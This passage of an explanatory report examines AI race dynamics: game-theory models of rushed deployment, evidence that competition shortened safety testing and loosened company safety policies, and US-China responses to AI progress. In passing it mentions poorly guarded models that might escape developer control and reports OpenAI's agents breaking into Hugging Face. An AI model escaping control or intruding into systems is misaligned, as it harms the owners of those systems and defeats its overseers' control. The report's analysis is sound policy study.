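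Suppose the prize for deploying first is worth 40, deployment costs 10, and the system works with a probability of 0.8. If it fails, each player loses 200, whoever deployed it. A player that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −18. A player that lets its rival deploy instead gets no prize and can expect −0.2 × 200 = −40. Deploying first has a negative expected payoff, but it is 22 better than letting the rival deploy.

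Doubling the loss from the catastrophe to 400 makes the two results −58 and −80, but the difference is still 22. Both players face the same expected loss whether they lead or follow, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

In this example, a player will deploy for any prize above 12.5, although deployment is worth its risks only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, and its upper end reaches 112.5 when the loss is 400. Tan says nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive.

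A player has more reason to hurry if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system would work with a probability of 0.8 and its rival's with a probability of only 0.7. It then expects to lose 60 instead of 40 by letting the rival go first, so its incentive to hurry rises from 22 to 42. Founders who entered the race because they thought somebody careful should win it were reasoning in much the same way. In Tan's model, players who think like this deploy sooner the more they fear a catastrophe.

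Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also contains a trap of this kind. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's result depends on assuming that if one player waits, the rival deploys at the moment that player would have, with the same chance of failure. He leaves out the case where neither deploys, which would give both players 0 in the example, better than −18. Tan defends this omission by arguing that the race is already under way and each player expects the other to accelerate. He contrasts this situation with a 2025 RAND study in which players decide before the race starts and a severe enough danger makes mutual restraint stable.

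In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reduce the danger by waiting. If the leader pauses, the frontier stops advancing until its rival catches up, and the rival can respond by pausing too. The expected loss from disaster is therefore greater for racing than for pacing, so it doesn't cancel out when a firm compares the two. The firms also earn profits along the way that a disaster would end, whereas Tan's players compete for one prize that goes almost entirely to the winner.

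AI development since 2022 has looked more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. The same few companies have released one AI system after another and watched what the others did. Tan's model would fit better if a developer or government came to believe that the next system would decide the race and that its rival was about to switch one on.

Tan expects that seeing rivals' progress will have opposite effects at different times. If reliable inspection shows that a rival is years away from AGI, the leader can take more care. Once inspection shows that one player has nearly reached AGI, the player behind may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. He therefore wants inspection combined with an agreement to share the prize. In the numerical example above, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would remove the reason to deploy too early.

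### What seeing a rival does

Seeing a rival's capabilities can start a race between close competitors or let them trust each other enough to slow down. Which effect is stronger depends on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Seeing a rival tends to speed up the race if | Seeing a rival tends to support restraint if |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rivals | They are nearly level | One is far ahead and the other can accept it |
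| Decisiveness | A small edge settles the race | Luck still matters a good deal |
| Hostility | A rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster | A rival's success is tolerable |
| Chance to respond | Each side makes one final choice | Each side can slow down or resume as the other does |
| Effect of waiting | The rival will go ahead anyway, just as dangerously | Slowing down together reduces the danger |
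| What rivals can see | Claims, or finished products that appear late | Internal progress, reliably and soon |

For AI today, some of these assumptions favour a race and others don't. The leading companies are close together, which makes a race more likely, but they can respond to one another repeatedly, which may make it less likely. Hostility is probably lower between two American companies than between the American and Chinese governments, so the same disclosure might ease one rivalry and intensify the other.

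All these models describe what rivals learn, and most rivals can learn it without a public sensation. An evaluator's report that only the other developers read could support pacing without exciting investors. A hugely popular chatbot attracts money and attention but reveals little to competitors about what its maker is training in private.

In these models, the set of competitors is also fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues say they leave out the decision to enter a race, and Fudenberg and Koh model two firms with no third able to enter. But an impressive demonstration can bring in new developers, and in Armstrong's formulas that can undo the benefit of less hostility. When everyone's capabilities are known and µ is 2, the risk of disaster is 42% with two bitterly hostile teams and 45% with five teams that are half as hostile.

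## Has competition weakened safety practice at AI companies?

OpenAI has cut the time it spends testing some of its models, and Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to stop when its safeguards fall behind. In both cases, people involved blamed competition. Over the same years, though, AI companies began publishing safety tests and policies that hardly existed before ChatGPT.

Critics often treat three claims as one: that companies spend less time testing each model, hold themselves to lower standards, and do less safety research. The evidence of hurried testing comes mostly from OpenAI, and the evidence of lower standards is in the companies' own policies. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether safety research has shrunk.

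### Less time before each release

In January 2023, a few weeks after Google's "code red" over ChatGPT, the New York Times described an internal presentation of Google's plans to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews. Those reviews dealt with harms such as bias rather than catastrophe, but a rival's popular product had evidently changed how Google weighed caution against speed.

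OpenAI's testing times are better documented. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had allowed six months for safety work on GPT-4 but set a launch date for the later GPT-4o that left staff about a week to test it for dangerous abilities. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported that competitive pressure had cut the time staff and outside testers had for their work from months to days. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also cites a CNBC report that some developers ran such tests only after release.

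Shorter testing can be as good as longer testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and a model that differs little from its predecessor needs fewer new checks. But some dangers take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

By September 2026, companies were releasing models very quickly. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies that month and gives a figure of 10 to 12 or more for the large American developers. The American figure includes variants and minor updates, and neither count measures how long companies spent on testing.

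Faster development can also put pressure on testing, even when companies release models no more often. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story from November 2026. At that pace, a company that releases models as often as before has about twice as much new ability to check each time. METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI, which now helps to build its successors.

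Competition still affects safety practice. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. If he is right, competition is pushing the company towards using AI to improve AI, which it thinks could leave too little time for testing.

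The evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests between 2023 and 2025 is strong, although most of it comes from unnamed people. Google planned to speed up its reviews, but there is no record of how long they took. There is even less evidence about the Chinese developers.

### Promises with exceptions for rivals

Policies are easier to check than testing times, because companies publish them. In a safety framework, a developer states which abilities it would consider dangerous and what protections it will put in place before going further. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

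Later versions of these policies allowed companies to relax their own safeguards in response to competitors. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but it must first confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

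The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a pathogen, refusing the same request stops only people who can't or won't use that chatbot. The argument is weaker for dangers that grow with the number of unsafe systems. If each poorly guarded model might escape its developer's control, every additional one raises the chance of disaster.

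The requirement to stay more careful than the rival also permits weak safeguards. If one developer releases a dangerous system with almost no protection, the others can drop most of theirs and still be more careful. A single careless release could therefore weaken safeguards at several companies. The clause alone doesn't show that OpenAI has ever weakened its safeguards.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company had promised to delay development that might be dangerous, but The Edge Singapore reports that it will no longer do so if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company's main reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers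 do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the company gave competition as the reason. The exception may also cover most situations in practice. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months doesn't count as a significant lead, the promise to delay will seldom apply. It won't apply in close races, which are the most dangerous in several of the theoretical models.

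Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure never gave much protection. They can also point out that Anthropic then delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks that winter, before any law required its rivals to do the same. The new policy commits the company to a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

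Whether standards have fallen depends on the starting point. In 2022 no frontier developer had published a framework like these. OpenAI published a safety document for its image generator DALL·E 2 that April, but such documents became common only after ChatGPT. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute that November, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed in 2025. Companies now promise and disclose far more than they did before ChatGPT, but Anthropic promises less than it did in 2023. The excitement over chatbots probably contributed to both changes, since it gave governments a reason to ask for safety policies and gave companies stronger rivals.

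### Less safety research?

No frontier developer appears to publish its spending on safety research in a form that outsiders can compare from year to year. That spending could easily have risen in absolute terms while falling as a share of the total, but outsiders can't tell whether it has. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. As a hypothetical example, if safety work had taken 10% of the earlier sum and 5% of the later one, it would still have grown from $233 million to about $448 million. The actual shares are unknown because the reported figures don't separate safety from other uses.

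In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. Some of the staff moved to other groups, so the closure doesn't show how much research the company lost.

Trout cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70% said safety research should have more or much more priority, up from 68% the year before. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which suggests that researchers saw work on catastrophic dangers as especially neglected. But they could want more safety research even if it were already growing fast.

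Some areas of safety research have grown from almost nothing. Trout traces two of them, controlling AI systems that can't be trusted and systematically testing for dangerous abilities, to papers published about a year after ChatGPT's release. The Alignment Research Center had tried such tests on GPT-4 somewhat earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched a set of planned "moonshot" safety research projects. The total amount of safety research therefore seems unlikely to have fallen. Its share of spending may plausibly have fallen, but no published data could confirm this.

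### Which safety work competition rewards

Trout writes mainly about insurance, but he draws on a large economic literature about accidents to ask when competition makes companies careful. The answer depends largely on who gets hurt. A power tool may injure its buyer, so a safer tool is a better product and can win customers. People who live near a leaking waste plant aren't its customers, so the plant gains no sales by fixing the leak. Companies whose products are close substitutes may even spend more on safety than is efficient, to take buyers from one another. Companies spend too little when buyers can't tell how safe a product is.

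Competition gives AI companies a reason to stop chatbots from making things up. These errors annoy users and discourage banks from relying on chatbots for important work, so the company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Companies also risk losing customers they already have. By September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company's share filing warned that new abilities might emerge only after release, forcing it to withdraw, retrain or modify models "at significant expense". Lawyers list even remote risks in such filings, but this one would be costly.

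Companies have little commercial reason to prevent a rare catastrophe, because doing so wins few customers and the victims would mostly be outsiders. Safety research also has to be paid for in advance, which is harder to justify for a company with a smaller share of the market. Suppose a safety technique costs $100 million to develop and saves $20 million in expected accident costs for every $1 billion of sales. One company with $10 billion of sales would save $200 million, so it would develop the technique. If five companies had $2 billion of sales each, each would save only $40 million, and none would develop it alone. If rivals can copy the result, each company has a further reason to wait for another to pay.

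The companies also share a reputation. Trout expects an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry, yet a careless company can benefit from the trust its more careful competitors have earned. He thinks insurers could help because they care about losses rather than which customer wins the race. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents, but he has an interest in this remedy because he works for a company that insures AI risks.

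He also argues that start-ups neglect remote disasters because they fear running out of money first. That was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, at least for the leaders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. But the company must still keep selling to pay for its computing deals, which a tally cited by the Indian Express puts at as much as $807 billion over the next ten years, some of it conditional. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its training delay, which suggests that investors didn't mind the caution, though this is weak evidence.

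Trout concludes that competition is driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk. His theory explains why that could happen, but his evidence that it has happened is mainly the press reports, the closure of OpenAI's team and the survey. Evidence from other industries is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

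### What experts expect from competition

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe systems more likely. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

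For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming companies and governments would add no new precautions and once assuming they would add "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity without new precautions.

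| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm without new precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Experts rated racing as severe as the dangerous abilities it might release, but expected ordinary precautions to cut its chance of causing catastrophe by more than half. They may consider racing fairly easy to restrain. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting ratings also have more room to fall, and their study design can't separate the two explanations. Racing also didn't make the top five when each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came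 first, with 26.8%.

The percentages look more alarming than they are, partly because the Delphi study counted a financial loss above $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died. That is a much lower bar than mass death or permanent loss of human control. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Some of the Delphi experts had nominated themselves, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good records do. The panel was also judging future harm, so its ratings can't show whether companies have already become less careful.

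The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, most responsible for reducing these risks. Saeri and colleagues worry that safeguards from both could weaken at once, because a developer that falls behind competitors by taking precautions has a reason to press governments for looser rules.

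## How do governments react to a rival's visible AI progress?

A government that fears falling behind in AI can spend heavily on a national programme, relax the rules for its own developers or cut its rival off from advanced chips. People who expect impressive demonstrations to start races between states often compare them to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. The comparison fits AI only partly, because China and the United States had already begun many of the policies that people now trace to AlphaGo or DeepSeek, although the demonstrations probably made officials more ambitious.

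### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which comes from China, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away. In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities reportedly stopped broadcasters from showing the match live. Eight weeks later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The council wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

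In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment". Some direct evidence supports this. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the New York Times in July 2017 that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol had made a deep impression on politicians. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, found that the match also prompted high-level seminars among officers and strategists.

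But Chinese planning had begun before the match. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, publicly proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project. That July, the State Council made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" plan. In March 2016, one day after AlphaGo's last game against Lee, China's legislature approved a five-year plan that mentioned AI. The match came too late to have influenced that plan. Four government agencies followed with a three-year AI plan in May. Chinese planners could also study two reports on AI policy that the White House published in October 2016, and their later plan resembled them in several ways.

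China would therefore almost certainly have had a national AI policy without AlphaGo. The earlier documents treated AI as a branch of internet or industrial policy, whereas the 2017 plan made it a national priority in its own right. AlphaGo most plausibly influenced the decision to give AI that higher priority, and perhaps the timing.

### Chip controls before ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, without a licence. This is the most consequential American move against Chinese AI so far, and it came 54 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which made most people notice the technology.

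American officials justified the controls by pointing to supercomputers, weapons development and surveillance. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had explained the broader thinking that September, saying the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Visible Chinese progress may still have played some part. In July 2022 analysts found that the Chinese chip-maker SMIC was producing more advanced chips than many outsiders had thought it could. The finding drew attention mainly from specialists.

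The case shows that a state can escalate without an attention-grabbing AI demonstration, but not that such demonstrations have no effect. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, when ChatGPT was famous, but mainly to stop Nvidia from selling China slightly weaker chips that it had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

ChatGPT had a clearer effect in China itself, where companies and investors hurried to fund large models. Baidu presented its own chatbot in March 2023 and Alibaba followed in April. The government's first formal response to the new chatbots, on 11 April, was to publish draft rules that would require companies to pass a security review before offering generative AI to the public. On 28 April the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, urged the country to take the development of AGI seriously and to guard against its risks.

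Chinese officials softened the rules before they took effect in August, partly by exempting systems that companies did not offer to the public. They seem to have wanted to control what chatbots told people without holding back the companies that made them. Regulation had also begun before ChatGPT. Chinese agencies approved rules on AI-generated text and images five days before it appeared.

### DeepSeek's R1

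DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it for free. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions on their models. The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model R1 was built on. It covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or chip purchases.

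DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost in late December, and the stock market barely reacted. R1 came with a chatbot app, which reached the top of Apple's American download chart a week after the launch. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value, the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history. Evidence that DeepSeek could train good models cheaply had been public for a month before it drew wide attention. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

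Much of the American policy that people associate with the DeepSeek shock was already in place or on its way. The US and Dutch governments had blocked sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China since 2019, and Washington had banned sales of fast AI memory to China in December 2024. The outgoing Biden administration announced worldwide limits on AI chip exports a week before DeepSeek released R1. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's AI order, and on 23 January, four days before the market fell, he told his staff to prepare a plan for American leadership in AI. The White House published the plan in July under the title "Winning the Race".

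US policy afterwards does not look like a steady reaction to a frightening rival. Several states and federal agencies responded directly to DeepSeek by banning its app from official devices, but their concern was data security. In April 2025 the federal government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made for that market, then reversed the decision in July. In January 2026 it approved sales of the much stronger H200. The latest tightening, on 16 November 2026, came amid a spying controversy at Nvidia, so it is hard to attribute to any Chinese model.

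The main political effect of DeepSeek's R1 model was probably to strengthen arguments that people were already making. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was among those who said that the export controls had failed. Supporters of the controls could answer that DeepSeek had relied on American chips and that Washington should enforce the rules better. Some Americans also concluded that Washington should run a state-led AI programme. A demonstration during a policy dispute can make the dispute more important without determining which way policy moves.

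### How far behind is China?

The measured gap is how far apart American and Chinese models are on tests. The perceived gap is how close people believe the race to be, and it can change in a week while the measured gap hardly moves. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, has collected several ways of estimating the gap.

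| What the estimate compares | How far China is behind |
|---|---|
| Released models, by test scores | About 7 months |
| The same, allowing for American models not yet released | About 9 months |
| What computing power alone would predict | About 13 months |
| Models China could build if it could not learn from American ones | 13–14 months |

The extra two months in the second row are one analyst's guess. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so comparing release dates makes China's lag look shorter than it is.

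The third row comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Past progress suggests that this advantage, which is four doublings, is worth about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is thought to recover about six and a half of those months, the same benefit as two doublings, or four times as many chips.

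Anthropic has accused Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months for this purpose. The think tank had little evidence for calculating the benefit. 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both rely on its calculation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

If the estimate is roughly right, an impressive Chinese model is partly evidence of American progress. A government that sees only the finished model may conclude that China could have built it alone.

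The same lag in months can also mean a different gap in ability. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen faster since April 2024, so a seven-month lag now equals nearly 9 points, compared with less than 5 before. If equal steps on the index mean equal steps in ability, which critics dispute, a seven-month lag would leave China further behind in ability now than it did before.

### Why Americans fear losing anyway

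Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that fear of losing to China rests less on test scores than on selected examples of Chinese strength. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, none had a clear answer. They favoured policies that implied a bigger lead is always better, much as Sullivan said in 2022. If nobody agrees on how big the lead should be, it can never be big enough to justify slowing down. This matters now that Dario Amodei has said that how much American companies can slow down depends on how far ahead of China they are.

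She examines several supposed Chinese advantages, including talent and electricity. Prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

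China's supposed advantage in data also appears limited. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and the big Chinese platforms close their content to outsiders and seldom share data with one another. Developers also rely less on raw text than they did. According to estimates she cites, OpenAI and Anthropic used 67% of their combined computing power on initial training in early 2024 and would use about 7% by late 2026. The share used on later stages of training, which need specialised data, would rise from about 5% to 55%.

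Qian thinks people mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements, resources for useful abilities, and a few cases for the whole picture. Anxiety about losing then leads them to believe the examples that confirm it. She argues convincingly that these advantages would do little for China's frontier models over the next year or two. Her evidence that anxiety drives American policy is thinner, because it consists mostly of conversations and public arguments. The figure on researchers also covers only people who had already moved to the United States. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of them are staying there to work. The figure and this trend can both be accurate, and the trend would matter more in ten years than in one.

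Some people who warn that the race is close may have motives other than fear. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted, but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Nvidia's Huang, who said that China was "nanoseconds behind", wanted to sell it more chips. Such sales could erode an American lead that depends on chips, though both men could argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

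The lag may understate China's strength for better reasons than the examples Qian rejects. A country gains from AI by using it, so one that is seven months behind at the frontier but quicker to put AI into factories, phones and weapons could still gain more. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, which has made the models popular even in the United States. An average across many tests can also hide a narrower gap in important abilities. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that China is closest in programming, the ability most useful for building better AI and for breaking into computers.

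The point about programming is more serious for catastrophic risk. The argument about adoption is less certain, because the political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that China is comparatively weak at spreading new technology through its economy. Ding's work has done much to show that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, but ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

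### Is China racing towards AGI?

Whether these fears are justified depends partly on what China is trying to do. On one reading, its government mainly wants to put existing AI to work. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI Plus" programme, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. After DeepSeek's success, local governments and hospitals hurried to install its models, though few tried to build better ones. Beijing also told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying H200 chips to protect China's chip industry. If it had expected AGI to be decisive within two years, it would probably have let them buy the chips.

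The other reading is that the government is preparing for a longer race. Protecting the chip industry makes sense if China expects to need its own supply later. The 2017 plan aimed to make China the leader by 2030, and the Politburo has mentioned AGI, although the Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek has always described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

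Chinese companies behave as if they were racing. They have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards because these fall just under the export limits. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so an all-out effort would need much more state money.

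The evidence is consistent with companies racing while their government mostly wants the benefits of AI soon and independence from American chips later. The government's priorities could change if its leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. American officials could contribute to that change if they mistake the companies' ambitions for a state plan.

### Talking to each other

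The American and Chinese governments have also responded to AI's progress by talking. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Relations over AI then worsened. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

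By September, AI had become part of trade diplomacy. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who said the two sides had discussed AI within their trade consultations for the first time. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Beijing announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

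The agreement came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while company leaders were publicly campaigning for a slower pace. Alarming behaviour by AI, rather than a rival's success, therefore plausibly helped bring it about, though both governments also had trade reasons to announce something friendly.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, describes how the channel might work. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. They would also have to assign technical staff. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into a computer system in the other country. Without a warning, the victim could mistake the accident for an attack.

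Progress since then has been slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a 10 November speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing. A week later, neither government had explained who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

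Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump said afterwards that minimal safeguards would be a good thing, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentioned only keeping AI under human control and gave no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

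Bessent also said that the understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. Through the channel, each government would at best learn about the other's accidents. To slow down together, rivals would also need to see each other's internal progress, which neither government has publicly offered to show.

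No report of a separate November round of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. Other US-China contacts have been more regular. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a two-day meeting of defence officials in early November on crisis communication, and naval safety talks in Shanghai later that month. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

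## Would a Manhattan Project for AI raise or lower the risk?

The American and Chinese governments have so far left frontier AI development to companies. Since 2024, some Americans have wanted Washington to take charge of it through a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Supporters think one well-guarded national project would be safer than several companies racing, and would stop a dictatorship from building advanced AI first. Opponents think it would provoke other countries to race. As of late 2026, no government is known to have started such a project. The Genesis Mission, which American officials have compared with the Manhattan Project, mostly pays scientists to use AI.

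### How AI became a security question

The US government treated AI as a matter of national security before ChatGPT. Congress created a commission on AI and national security in 2018, and in 2021 the commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. Similar worries about weapons and surveillance led the government to impose chip controls in October 2022.

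The case for a Manhattan Project for AI depends on the claim that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term for a lead large enough to let whoever holds it dominate the world.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the claim to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI by about 2027 and predicted that the US government would end up running its own project. He warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Also in 2024, Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

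In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. The government would have worked through existing companies rather than replacing them. The recommendation was not binding, and Congress has not set up such a programme.

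### What the Genesis Mission pays for

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes a platform that connects the department's 17 national laboratories with companies including Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia. The table compares the mission with the Manhattan Project and the commission's proposal.

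| Feature | Atomic project, 1942–45 | Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money | About $2 billion | Long-term contracts with companies | More than $5 billion committed by agencies |
| Centralisation | Purpose-built secret sites | Not spelled out | A shared platform for many institutions |
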